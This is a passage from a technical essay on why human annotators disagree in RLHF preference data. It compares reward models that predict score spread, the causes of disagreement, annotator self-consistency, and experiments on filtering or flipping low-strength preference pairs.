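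To find pairs that annotators disagree on, the researchers compute |μ(A) − μ(B)| − λ(σ(A) + σ(B)), tuning λ on 500 examples. A low value suggests disagreement. With λ = 1, the near-equal pair scores −0.46 and the necklace pair scores −2.3.

### How well the predictions match the votes

Zhang and colleagues also tested a classifier that predicts what share of annotators would give a response each of HelpSteer2's five ratings. They used the joint probability of a 1 and a 5 to measure disagreement. The table gives the accuracy at predicting individual annotators' choices, followed by the AUROC for finding divided pairs.

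| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3%, 0.458 | 68.3%, 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8%, 0.438 | 67.8%, 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, wins and losses only | 53.3%, 0.549 | 57.4%, 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, all answers | 66.4%, 0.615 | 68.4%, 0.582 |
| Five-class classifier | not applicable | 65.9%, 0.648 |

The mean-and-variance model trained on all answers predicts disagreement and still predicts preferences as accurately as Bradley-Terry does. The classifier is two or three points less accurate on preferences, but it is the best at identifying pairs on which annotators disagree.

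Even 0.648 is modest. Suppose annotators are strongly divided on 15% of pairs, as in HelpSteer2, and agree on the rest. Suppose also that the classifier's scores for the two groups follow normal curves of the same width. A threshold low enough to catch half of the divided pairs would also flag about 30% of the agreed ones. Only 23% of the flagged pairs would be divided, compared with 15% if pairs were flagged at random. A developer who has several votes on a pair should therefore trust the votes, and use the prediction where there are none.

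The same limit appears in work on graded ratings outside RLHF. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), predicted variance rose with actual variance but clustered in the middle of the range, so the models were poor at separating moderate from high disagreement. Some models that predicted the whole distribution of ratings tracked disagreement better than models that predicted variance directly, which is consistent with the classifier's advantage here.

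### Two camps and a single peak

The classifier may also do better because it can represent a distribution with more than one peak, which a normal distribution cannot. If half of annotators would give the video game answer a 5 and half a 1, the best-fitting normal curve peaks at 3, a rating nobody would give. A five-class classifier can put half its probability on 1 and half on 5.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) take this objection furthest in *Diffusion Reward Models*. Their model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score for a given prompt and response, much as image generators turn noise into a picture. Repeating this many times gives a sample of scores whose distribution can have any shape. They compared the samples with repeated human annotations and report that the distributions have more distinct peaks where people disagree more.

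However, the version they trained on comparisons has no ratings to learn from, so it gives every chosen response a fixed positive target and every rejected one a fixed negative target, one point apart. A mediocre response beats poor ones and loses to good ones, so similar mediocre responses will appear in the data with both targets. The model could then predict two peaks for a response that everyone agrees is mediocre.

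*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* makes a similar claim for its model, which predicts a distribution over ratings from 1 to 9 that can also have several peaks. But for any single hard label, the loss never penalises shifting the preferred response's distribution towards higher ratings or the rejected response's towards lower ones. The model can learn two peaks only from conflicting labels on similar responses, so a developer who filters out those conflicts removes the data it would need.

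Separate distributions for A and B also can't show whether the people who like A are the ones who dislike B. When they are, the two scores are negatively correlated. If both standard deviations are 1 and the correlation is −1, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 2, compared with 1.41 for independent scores. The mean-and-variance model never has a negative correlation ρ, so it must overestimate the individual spreads to fit the votes.

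### Inferring disagreement from ordinary labels

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) try to find disagreement in data with only one vote per pair and no ratings. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences an annotator's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they had.

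Their example is a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a U.S. aid program for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose 80% of users gain 0.1 from leaving it out, and 20% gain 1 from including it. Including it produces an average gain of 0.2 per user, compared with 0.08 for leaving it out. But 80% of votes favour leaving it out, so the reward model scores those answers 1.39 higher.

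Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others. The ranking doesn't depend on how strong the preferences are. They add that annotators therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence the model.

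Their remedy is to learn a distribution of scores from the same wins and losses. In the mean-and-variance form, with Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the model assumes

```
P(A over B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )
```

A response's results against different opponents can reveal the spread of its scores. For example, a response whose mean score is 2 points above its opponent's wins 92% of the votes if both have a standard deviation of 1, but only 74% if its own standard deviation rises to 3. A response that does well against strong opponents but keeps losing votes to weak ones probably divides people. RLHF datasets rarely compare one response with many others, so the model has to pool what it learns from similar responses to different prompts.

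The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, which mixes comparisons judged for helpfulness with others judged for harmlessness. The model had no information about which standard applied to each pair, but it predicted a wide spread where the two standards conflict.

In the test by Zhang and colleagues, this approach did worse than their own. The approach's loss treats the two scores as independent, ignores ties, and counts slight and significant preferences the same. Both pairs in the worked example look like 60% wins under that loss. On HelpSteer2, however, the two methods were almost equal at finding divided pairs (0.573 and 0.582). The approach's 53.3% accuracy on MultiPref is so close to guessing that the training run may have gone badly, which would make it a poor test of the idea.

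### Why comparisons don't fix the scale

The means and standard deviations in one column of the worked example are five times those in the other, and this factor cancels in the formula above. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that comparisons alone cannot determine the factor.

The scale factor matters because every comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, so the factor could differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the fit. A spread of 2 on one prompt might then mean no more than a spread of 0.4 on another. The network's shared parameters make this less likely, but the loss doesn't penalize it. The thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5 used by Zhang and colleagues do fix the scale, provided annotators give graded answers.

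Fang and colleagues pin it down with two anchors, which are fixed quality levels τ₁ and τ₂ on the score scale. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that a response scores above each level, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Two equations then determine the two unknowns:

```
σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)
μ = τ₁ + σ z₁
```

Suppose the levels are −1 and 1. A response that scores above the low level 98% of the time and above the high level 2% of the time has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.5, so nearly everyone finds it middling. A second response that scores above them 60% and 40% of the time also has a mean of 0, but its standard deviation is about 4.

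Preference datasets rarely include such labels, so the researchers generated them with a reward model from Skywork or with one of two DeepSeek models as an LLM judge. They placed the levels at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the judge's scores, and trained on both the anchor labels and soft labels from the votes. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for models of one and eight billion parameters. "Gaussian" is the mean-and-variance model without anchors, and the last column gives the range over the three sources of anchor labels. In PersonalLLM, the votes come from ten reward models instead of people.

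| Training data and model size | Bradley-Terry, soft labels | Bradley-Terry, majority | Gaussian | With anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 55.6–67.0% |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% | 69.0% | 78.3% | 80.7–83.1% |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 72.7–74.9% |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1% | 85.1% | 88.2% | 87.6–88.8% |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 70.0–71.6% |
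| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 70.3–71.7% |

The anchors help a lot on MultiPref and little elsewhere. The Gaussian model without anchors beats both Bradley-Terry versions with eight billion parameters. This model is close to the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues but uses soft labels, so its result is another reason to doubt that their method's poor accuracy in the earlier test was inherent to the method.

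It's less clear that the gains come from fixing the scale. The anchor labels also carry the judge's information about quality, and the Skywork judge scores 93.1% on RewardBench. None of the Bradley-Terry models in the comparison were trained with these labels. But copying the judge can't explain all of the gains, since the eight-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref with labels from the smaller DeepSeek judge scored 83.1%, slightly above that judge's own 81.7%.

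A single judge's labels also contain no disagreement between people. In the researchers' simulation, each anchor label was a fresh draw from the true distribution of scores, and the method recovered both the means and the spreads. But with one judge per response, a wide spread may only mean that the judge's rating was hard to predict. The researchers discarded every pair whose votes split evenly, which removed some of the most divided pairs.

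### What to do with a predicted spread

A training pipeline that passes only the mean to the policy doesn't directly use the spread, but the means may still differ from Bradley-Terry scores. In the worked example, the same 60-to-40 split produces a mean difference of 0.1 for the near-equal pair and 0.5 for the necklace pair. The policy will therefore favour the majority's choice more strongly where people care more. That is reasonable if the goal is average satisfaction, but it disadvantages a minority that feels just as strongly.

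The most tested use of these predictions is to penalise responses whose scores vary widely between annotators, for example by ranking each response by the score that 90% of annotators would exceed, μ − 1.28σ. Suppose an answer to a dangerous request has a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, because it is helpful but harmful. A refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The answer has the higher mean, but the penalty lowers its score to −1.56 and the refusal's to 0.12. Siththaranjan and colleagues report that this kind of penalty sharply reduced how often their model preferred responses that complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

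Fang and colleagues tested the penalty on ordinary requests. A small Llama model wrote up to 64 responses to each of 500 prompts, and the reward model picked one. Heavier penalties led to better picks. Separately, they trained policies by reinforcement learning. The reward model with anchors stayed effective, while the Gaussian model and the majority-label model soon deteriorated as the policy learned to exploit them. In both experiments, UltraRM, a reward model that gives each response a single score, did the final scoring. The results therefore suggest that the penalty avoids mistakes, but they can't show whether it serves people who disagree.

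A penalty also lowers the score of any contested response, so it would push the policy towards refusing the video game request even though three of five annotators preferred the answer. A developer who wants that outcome could write it into the guidelines instead.

The developer could instead send pairs with a wide predicted spread to more annotators. Wang and colleagues tested part of this by letting their diffusion model abstain when its predictions were uncertain, and they report that its decisions improved. That supports using the spread to choose which pairs to recheck, but it doesn't show how much the extra votes would improve a reward model. If the predictions were as accurate as the five-class classifier's, most of those votes would go to pairs on which people already agree.

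Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divided pairs or handling them specially during RLHF, and they used their classifier to find divisive prompts in a benchmark. They leave training a policy on predicted spread to future work. Such a policy might ask which reading the user meant, or give a short verdict on the necklace followed by the longer list. A spread penalty could indirectly encourage clarifying questions, if few people mind being asked. Suppose an answer to one reading of "Pretend you are a postgresql server" has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a clarifying question has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. After subtracting one standard deviation, the question scores −0.2 and the answer scores −1.0. But a bland reply with the same mean and spread as the question would score the same, because the spread doesn't show whether people disagree about what the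 user meant or about what a good answer is.

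## Whether annotators disagree by mistake or because they want different things

How the developer should treat a 3-to-2 vote on the necklace answers depends on why the annotators disagreed. If the two dissenters misread an answer or clicked the wrong button, the developer should drop their votes or ask someone to label the pair again, because keeping the split would train the reward model to predict mistakes. If the annotators disagreed about whether the guidelines reward brevity, the developer can add a rule to settle it. If three annotators prefer detail, two prefer brevity, and all five would choose the same way next month, the split is accurate information about what users want, and deleting or overruling it would lose that information.

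Researchers disagree about whether annotators' disagreements typically come from mistakes or from different preferences. Oprea and Bâra (2026) observe in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that some annotators value detailed explanations while others favour strict refusals, and describe the result as noise in the training data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that many of the annotators' answers are preferences at all.

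### What agreement rates can show

OpenAI reported that the annotators who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who labelled none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. The second group came from the same vendors but took no screening test, so screening didn't obviously raise agreement. In earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, no better than the InstructGPT contractors. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers about 63% of the time.

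People choosing at random between two responses would agree 50% of the time. The tasks and responses differed between these projects, so the rates don't show whose annotators were more careful. The 63% is the rate of agreement between crowd workers and researchers, and it could be low because the crowd workers were careless or because they were careful but wanted different things from the researchers.

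The same agreement rate can have very different causes, even within one project. The table describes four situations in which two annotators agree on 72.6% of pairs.

| Situation | One person asked twice agrees with themselves | Votes if many people label each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same preference but picks the wrong response 16.4% of the time | 72.6% | About 84 to 16 on every pair |
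| Nobody has a preference on 54.8% of pairs, so everyone picks at random | 72.6% | Even on 54.8% of pairs, unanimous on the rest |
| Two equal camps firmly want opposite responses on 54.8% of pairs | 100% | Even on 54.8% of pairs, unanimous on the rest |
| Two equal camps read the guidelines differently on 54.8% of pairs | 100% | Even on 54.8% of pairs, unanimous on the rest |

With random errors, the agreement rate is 0.836² + 0.164² = 0.726. In the other situations, annotators always agree on 45.2% of pairs and agree half the time on the rest, which also gives 0.726. Collecting many votes per pair would reveal errors that are spread evenly over the data. Asking the same person again would reveal who has no preference, but finding people who read the guidelines differently requires asking annotators for their reasons.

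### Coding the causes of disagreement

The most detailed attempt to identify the causes of disagreement is the taxonomy by Zhang and colleagues. They used MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and a version of HelpSteer2 with about 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators each. This version includes the pairs NVIDIA had removed for high disagreement. In HelpSteer2, the researchers counted a one-point difference between the two responses' ratings as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

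Preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% and 15% of all pairs, annotators significantly preferred opposite responses.

These shares don't rule out error. If four annotators all prefer the same response but each picks the wrong one 12% of the time, they will fail to agree on 40% of pairs. Indifference is a weaker explanation when annotators significantly prefer opposite responses, since people who see little difference between two responses have no reason to call either one much better. Careless reading could still produce such conflicts.

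To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers examined 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and grouped the causes into ten categories. Three of them coded 50 further pairs from each dataset and reached a kappa of just under 0.6, which counts two coders as agreeing only if they assigned exactly the same set of causes. Krippendorff's alpha, which gives some credit for partly overlapping sets, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. This level of agreement is reasonable for a judgement of this kind, but many individual pairs could have received a different code.

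| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
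| Refusal because of the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because a disagreement can have several causes. For example, a refusal can count once for its form and once for its grounds. The samples were small. With 100 coded pairs, a frequency of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and with 50 pairs it is 11. Verbosity is probably the most common cause in both datasets, but the gap between 14% and 24% for errors could be due to chance. The mix of causes also depends on the prompts. MultiPref takes some of its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which helps explain why refusals matter much more there.

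From this, Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements result from individual preferences rather than annotator errors. The frequencies don't quite establish that. The category for errors covers faults in a response, such as a false statement that some annotators miss or consider minor. It doesn't cover an annotator who stops reading the 356-word necklace answer halfway and picks the short one. A coder who compares the two answers will see that one is much longer and record verbosity as the reason for the disagreement. The researchers worked with existing annotations, so they couldn't ask the annotators what had happened. The 14% and 24% are therefore poor estimates of how often annotators make mistakes.

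Annotators may also disagree about length because they read the guidelines differently, rather than because their tastes differ. The taxonomy is good evidence of which response features people disagree about, and it gives guideline writers a list of topics to cover. It is weaker evidence that annotators would make the same choices if asked again.

### People who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who gave conflicting answers in PRISM, where people from many countries score chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rate how harmful prompts are. Both use a scale of about 100 points. The researchers used a language model to measure how similar prompts were, and looked for similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts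 within annotators.

By this measure, 20% of the similar pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. These rates depend heavily on the threshold. In a wider set of pairs, the researchers tried cutoffs based on how much each annotator's own scores varied. Raising the cutoff from one standard deviation to two lowered the rate from 46% to 21% in PRISM and from 31% to 15% in PluriHarms.

The larger problem is that similar prompts may not call for the same score. In PRISM, people score responses, but the researchers matched pairs by prompt. Someone can score a good answer 80 and a poor answer to the same question 40 without contradicting themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses.

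A check that the researchers present as evidence of robustness points to the same problem. In a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, 54–55% were inconsistent at every similarity cutoff, from loosely related prompts to identical ones. If people mainly contradicted themselves on the same content, stricter matching should have lowered the rate by removing pairs that deserved different scores. It made almost no difference, probably because the responses still varied even when the prompts matched. The cutoff that gives 20% in the main count gives 55% in the larger pool, so the result depends heavily on which pairs are included.

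The researchers found 44 cases in which someone scored an identical exchange differently, after also requiring that the same model had written both responses. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One person scored a simple reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, where the person has no real preference and answers only because the task requires it. They classified 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important. For example, someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. Such an answer can look balanced or evasive. Of the remaining five, four looked like confusion or inattention and one like a real but unsettled opinion.

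These cases are good evidence that some scores are unstable, but they can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Eighteen of the 44 were greetings, thanks and other generic exchanges, which developers may not need preferences about. Scores can also drift without changing which answer a person prefers, as when someone scores two answers 80 and 60 one day, and 60 and 40 the next.

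The PluriHarms result comes from only seven pairs of prompts. One researcher judged three pairs equivalent and the other four different enough that one prompt should get a higher harm rating. By that judgment, 392 of the 673 observations came from pairs whose prompts should not get the same score.

On the three equivalent pairs, annotators rated the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. The wording may still matter. One pair asks for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The version that mentions rapidly increasing reactivity and ignoring alarms averaged 80, and the other averaged 65. A shift shared by many people suggests that they saw a difference in danger or that the alarming words influenced them in the same way. Another pair asks how to find weaknesses in an app. Its versions averaged 48 and 49, but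 22% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart. This is better evidence of instability, because the wording shifted different people's ratings in opposite directions.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Here they measure inconsistency differently, by how much a person's ratings vary within a theme such as privacy, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. But prompts on the same theme can deserve different ratings. Annotators gave an average rating of 28 to a question about how a school records grades and 51 to one about the personal details it keeps. Someone who notices such differences may get a worse consistency score than someone who rates every privacy prompt 60.

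The less consistent annotators rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average, so a developer who removes them as unreliable may be removing a more permissive view of harm. Demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, and there was no distinct group of bad annotators, so dropping certain people is unlikely to solve the problem.

When one person's answers vary, that isn't always a mistake either. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who would choose response A three times out of four can have a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. A soft label of 0.75 would describe it well. But they object to giving the same treatment to people who have no preference, or whose answers change with the wording or the order of the responses.

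### When more than one answer is acceptable

Annotators can also disagree about which response is better while finding both acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how often people find several answers acceptable. They based prompts on topics from Malaysian online discussions, such as language policy, religion and work, and had three language models each respond to every prompt. Twenty Malaysian participants judged the responses, with three people assigned to each prompt. They marked each response as acceptable or not, gave a short reason, and could accept any number of the three, including none.

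After quality checks, the dataset had 107 prompts and 963 ratings. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses each had the support of two or more of the three judges. Participants accepted more than one response in 70% of cases. Chua and colleagues argue that choosing a single winner discards other answers that a majority supports, and that these answers can reflect different but valid points of view. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which can be 1957 for the Federation of Malaya or 1963 for the formation of Malaysia.

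Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each rating were an independent draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have two or more responses with majority support, and about 18% would have two or more with unanimous support. The study found 79% and 21.5%. These counts therefore provide little evidence that people share particular points of view, as opposed to accepting most answers.

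The researchers checked for indiscriminate acceptance and found that participants who accepted more responses were no less likely to agree with the majority. This is a weak check, because agreement with the majority is likely even by chance when only three people vote. Under the same random model, a response that one participant accepts would have majority support 88% of the time, since only one of the other two has to accept it.

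The judges' written reasons are better evidence of why they disagreed. For a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three judges accepted a response with practical advice. Two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations, saying it balanced them and gave realistic options. But the published examples are only a selection, and the 20 participants don't represent Malaysia as a whole.

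The study is more useful for what it suggests about forced choices. If two of the three responses were picked at random, a participant would have accepted both 41% of the time and rejected both 11% of the time. An ordinary comparison would still have required a winner in these cases, about half of the total. Some participants would have clearly preferred one of two acceptable answers, but others would have chosen arbitrarily, and the resulting split would look just like a conflict in preferences. A tie option would record this indifference more accurately, or developers could ask whether each response is acceptable before asking which is better. Either would be a more natural remedy than stricter quality control or a reward model that predicts spread.

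### Asking again, and asking why

Having the same person label some pairs twice would show how much disagreement comes from instability. Let q be the probability that a given person chooses response A in a given pair. Two labels from the same person then agree more often than two labels from different people by

```
self-agreement − agreement between people = 2 × Var(q)
```

where Var(q) is the variance of q across people, averaged over the pairs. If everyone has the same q, the two rates are equal and all the disagreement is instability.

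Suppose two annotators agree on 72.6% of comparisons, and an annotator who labels the same comparison twice gives the same answer 85% of the time. Of the 27.4 points of disagreement between annotators, 15 would remain if one person supplied both labels, and the other 12.4 come from lasting differences between people. This assumes that annotators don't remember their earlier answers, since remembering would make them look more consistent than they are.

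Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5 to 8% of items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. If annotators agree with themselves 85% of the time, 500 repeats would measure the overall rate to within about 3 percentage points. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but with 20 the margin of error is about 16 points, which is precise enough to identify only the least reliable annotators. For deciding what to do with disputed pairs, repeating those pairs would be more informative than repeating a random sample.

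For the necklace comparison, a developer could ask all five annotators again a week later and have each explain their choice in a sentence. If the two who chose the short answer switch and say they had missed part of the long one, relabelling has fixed an error. If they switch but can't name a difference, they probably have no preference, and the developer could reasonably drop their votes or record a tie.

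If annotators choose the short answer again because they think the guidelines ask for brevity, the developer should clarify the guidelines. If they say the user seemed to want a quick verdict, the prompt is missing information about the request, and the developer could add it or reward a clarifying question. If they simply like short answers, a soft label or a predicted spread preserves the difference in preference.

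Consistent answers aren't always correct. An annotator who wrongly preferred the Sieve of Eratosthenes may do so again and explain the choice confidently, and only a person who knows the mathematics would spot the mistake. Stated reasons can be unreliable too, since people may make them up afterwards. For the most important datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they understand the criteria. Changed reasons can also be informative. If an annotator calls the answer about Kanye balanced one week and evasive the next, the developer has found two criteria that the guidelines need to rank.

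## What ambiguous comparisons do to the reward model in experiments

If the Bradley-Terry model is correct and annotators make no mistakes, close comparisons should be the most useful ones a developer can buy. Statisticians measure how much one observation narrows down an unknown quantity with Fisher information. For a single label and the score difference between A and B, it is

```
information = p(1 − p)
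```

where p is the probability that an annotator prefers A. An evenly split pair gives 0.25, and a pair that splits 90 to 10 gives 0.09. With 100 labels, the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.20 for the even pair and 0.33 for the clear one. When one response nearly always wins, another win reveals little about whether its lead is large or very large.

Researchers who train reward models on close pairs nevertheless report that the models learn almost nothing from them. The labels on those pairs may be worse than the formula assumes, or a reward model may need something other than precise score differences for individual pairs. Both explanations are partly true.

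### When close pairs teach less

Mistakes spread evenly over the data can't explain it. If annotators accidentally flip a share ε of all labels, the information in one label becomes

```
information = (1 − 2ε)² v² / (ε(1 − ε) + (1 − 2ε)² v),   with v = p(1 − p)
```

For any ε below one half, this still rises with v, so the closer pair always carries more information. With 10% of labels flipped, the even pair gives 0.16 and the 90-to-10 pair only 0.035. The flips hurt the clear pair more because the size of its lead is estimated from its rare votes for the weaker response, which accidental votes obscure.

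Mistakes concentrated in close pairs can make those pairs less informative than clear ones. Suppose annotators label the 90-to-10 pairs carefully but answer at random on a share r of the even pairs, because they have given up looking for a difference. Each even pair then provides 0.25(1 − r)² units of information on average, which falls below the 0.09 from a 90-to-10 pair once r passes 40%.

When annotators see no difference between two answers, a shared habit does more damage than random choices. If they choose the longer answer 70% of the time, a reward model trained on many such pairs learns to add 0.85 to the longer answer's score. When 60% of people would prefer a shorter answer on its merits, its true lead of 0.41 is too small to offset that bonus, so the model scores the longer answer higher. Collecting more labels averages out random mistakes but reinforces the length bonus.

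Close pairs can also provide little information even when every label is correct. A reward model must learn which qualities make a response better so that it can score responses it has never seen. Suppose the score is a weight w times one quality, and two responses differ by x in that quality. The score difference is wx, and one label provides p(1 − p)x² of information about w, where p is the probability that the first response is preferred. The table assumes w = 1.

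| Difference in quality | Better response wins | Information about the score difference | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.249 | 0.002 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.240 | 0.04 |
| 2.20 | 90% | 0.090 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.17 |

By this measure, the best pairs are those where the votes split about 92 to 8. The reward model learns almost nothing from two nearly identical responses, because there is hardly any difference for the votes to reflect. It also learns little from pairs with a very clear winner, because the outcome is predictable.

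But a pair can also be close because two large differences cancel out. In the earlier example, one car journey is 3 points faster and the other is 3 points safer. If both weights are 1, people split evenly, and one label carries 0.25 × 3² = 2.25 units of information about either weight when the other is known. A label on a pair that differs only by 3 points in speed carries 0.41. So ambiguous comparisons include some of the least and some of the most informative pairs in a dataset, and an experiment that groups them by closeness averages over both kinds.

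### Ten reward models vote on the labels

The most detailed experiment, from Fudan University, is in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). The researchers set aside a tenth of the HH-RLHF dataset for validation and trained ten reward models from Llama 2 7B on the same comparisons in different random orders. A pair's preference strength is the labelled winner's score minus the loser's, averaged over the ten models. Lin and colleagues ignored the sign of the gap in their filter, but it matters here because a negative strength means that the models, on average, gave a higher score to the response the annotator rejected. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative strength, even though the models had trained on those labels.

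In one pair with a strength of 0.0027, a user wants help with a running routine and both responses just ask what kind. In another pair, with a strength of 9.16, a user asks for a singer's home address, and one response refuses while the other claims to supply it.

The researchers checked the measure on the validation data by having GPT-4 label the pairs and comparing its labels with the original ones. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest strength, 54.4% of pairs with strength near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength. The 54.4% agreement is consistent with the two responses being nearly equal. In the lowest-strength pairs, GPT-4 and the reward models mostly prefer the response the annotator rejected, which doesn't fit ambiguity.

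They then split the training data into tenths by strength and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set. The next two tenths, with strengths around zero, gave about 50% accuracy. Models trained on the remaining tenths did much better, although the strongest tenth didn't give the best results. On that tenth, the training loss fell quickly to zero while the validation loss rose, and the researchers think the model had learned superficial patterns. This fits the table above, where information about the weight falls again for very clear pairs.

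The poor result for the lowest fifth is partly due to how the researchers selected it. Suppose 70% of annotators firmly prefer long answers, 30% firmly prefer short ones, and one person labels each pair. The ten models learn to score long answers 0.85 higher, so pairs labelled by people who prefer short answers get a strength of −0.85 and the rest get +0.85. A new model trained on the lowest 30% would learn to prefer short answers and match only 30% of the validation labels. If those training labels were flipped, it would match 70%. This example produces the same pattern the researchers found, even though no annotator made a mistake.

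The example also shows that the near-zero group can leave out disputed pairs. Every pair in the example is disputed, but none has a strength near zero, because the models can give a disputed pair a large difference whenever most of the data leans one way. Small score gaps failed to identify divided pairs in *Diverging Preferences* for the same reason. The near-zero tenths in the Fudan experiment probably contain mostly pairs of similar responses, and few pairs on which people hold strong, opposing views.

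### Flipping, smoothing and margins

Wang and colleagues clearly raised accuracy by flipping the labels in the two lowest tenths and retraining on each separately. Smoothing the labels also reduced the harm from the lowest tenth. On the strongest tenth, smoothing kept the training loss from collapsing and improved the result, especially when combined with a margin.

On pairs between the 30th and 40th percentiles of preference strength, soft labels barely changed how well the reward model told similar responses apart, and a margin helped slightly. These soft labels came from smoothing, so they didn't record how annotators had split. Smoothing also doesn't change which response is labelled as better, and accuracy depends only on which response the model scores higher. The result is a good reason not to expect smoothing to improve a reward model's judgement of close pairs. It doesn't test whether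 labels based on vote shares stop the model from exaggerating small differences, which is their supporters' main reason for using them.

For Llama 2, Meta set the margin from the annotator's rating, whereas here it equals the pair's estimated strength, so HH-RLHF needs no extra annotation. (The printed formula is presumably a misprint, because it puts the margin outside the logistic function, where it would have no effect on training.) The researchers report that the margin helped on nearly all kinds of pairs.

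Experiments on the full dataset compared an ordinary reward model with four alternatives: flipping suspect labels, adding the margin, doing both, and combining the margin with smoothing for pairs of negative strength. They tested each model against the original human labels, GPT-4's labels, and the pairs on which the two agreed.

The results depended on whose labels counted as correct. For about the first 4,500 training steps, the ordinary model and the margin-only model were the most accurate on the original labels, but then their accuracy began to fall. On the other two validation sets their accuracy fluctuated, and the models with flipped or smoothed labels were steadier and better overall. Most of the differences between methods came from validation pairs with low or near-zero strength.

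The researchers conclude that the ordinary model had overfitted to noise in the human labels. But learning random mistakes in the training data can't help a model predict new random mistakes. If the ordinary model predicted held-out human labels better, it had most likely learned something systematic about the annotators. That could be a bad habit, such as favoring longer responses, or a preference that GPT-4 doesn't share. In the second case, flipping the labels would have removed the kind of disagreement some developers want to keep.

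The effect on policy training is easier to interpret. The researchers trained policies by reinforcement learning with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, to expose any weakness in the reward model. The policy drifted away quickly and erratically late in training with the ordinary and margin-only reward models, but moved at a steady rate with the three trained on flipped or smoothed labels. GPT-4 Turbo then judged answers to 100 harmful prompts and 100 ordinary requests. The improvement was clear on the harmful prompts but smaller on the ordinary requests, where it could be due to chance with only 100 prompts.

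All three of the steadier reward models changed the labels of pairs with negative strength, and none left out the pairs with strength near zero. The benefit to the policy is therefore evidence for correcting labels that look wrong, but only weak evidence about how to handle pairs that are merely close.

### Adding close pairs to clear ones

A reward model trained only on pairs of near-equal responses should score about 50% on ordinary comparisons, because those pairs contain no example of a good answer beating a bad one. Developers don't train on such pairs alone, though, and the effect of adding them to clear pairs can be very different.

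In this example, a reward model scores each answer as a weighted sum of its quality and length, with both weights starting at zero. In every clear pair, one answer is one unit better and one unit longer, and annotators prefer it 90% of the time. In every close pair, the answers are equally good, one is one unit longer, and annotators split evenly. The table shows the weights the model learns and how much higher it scores an answer that is one unit better but one unit shorter than another.

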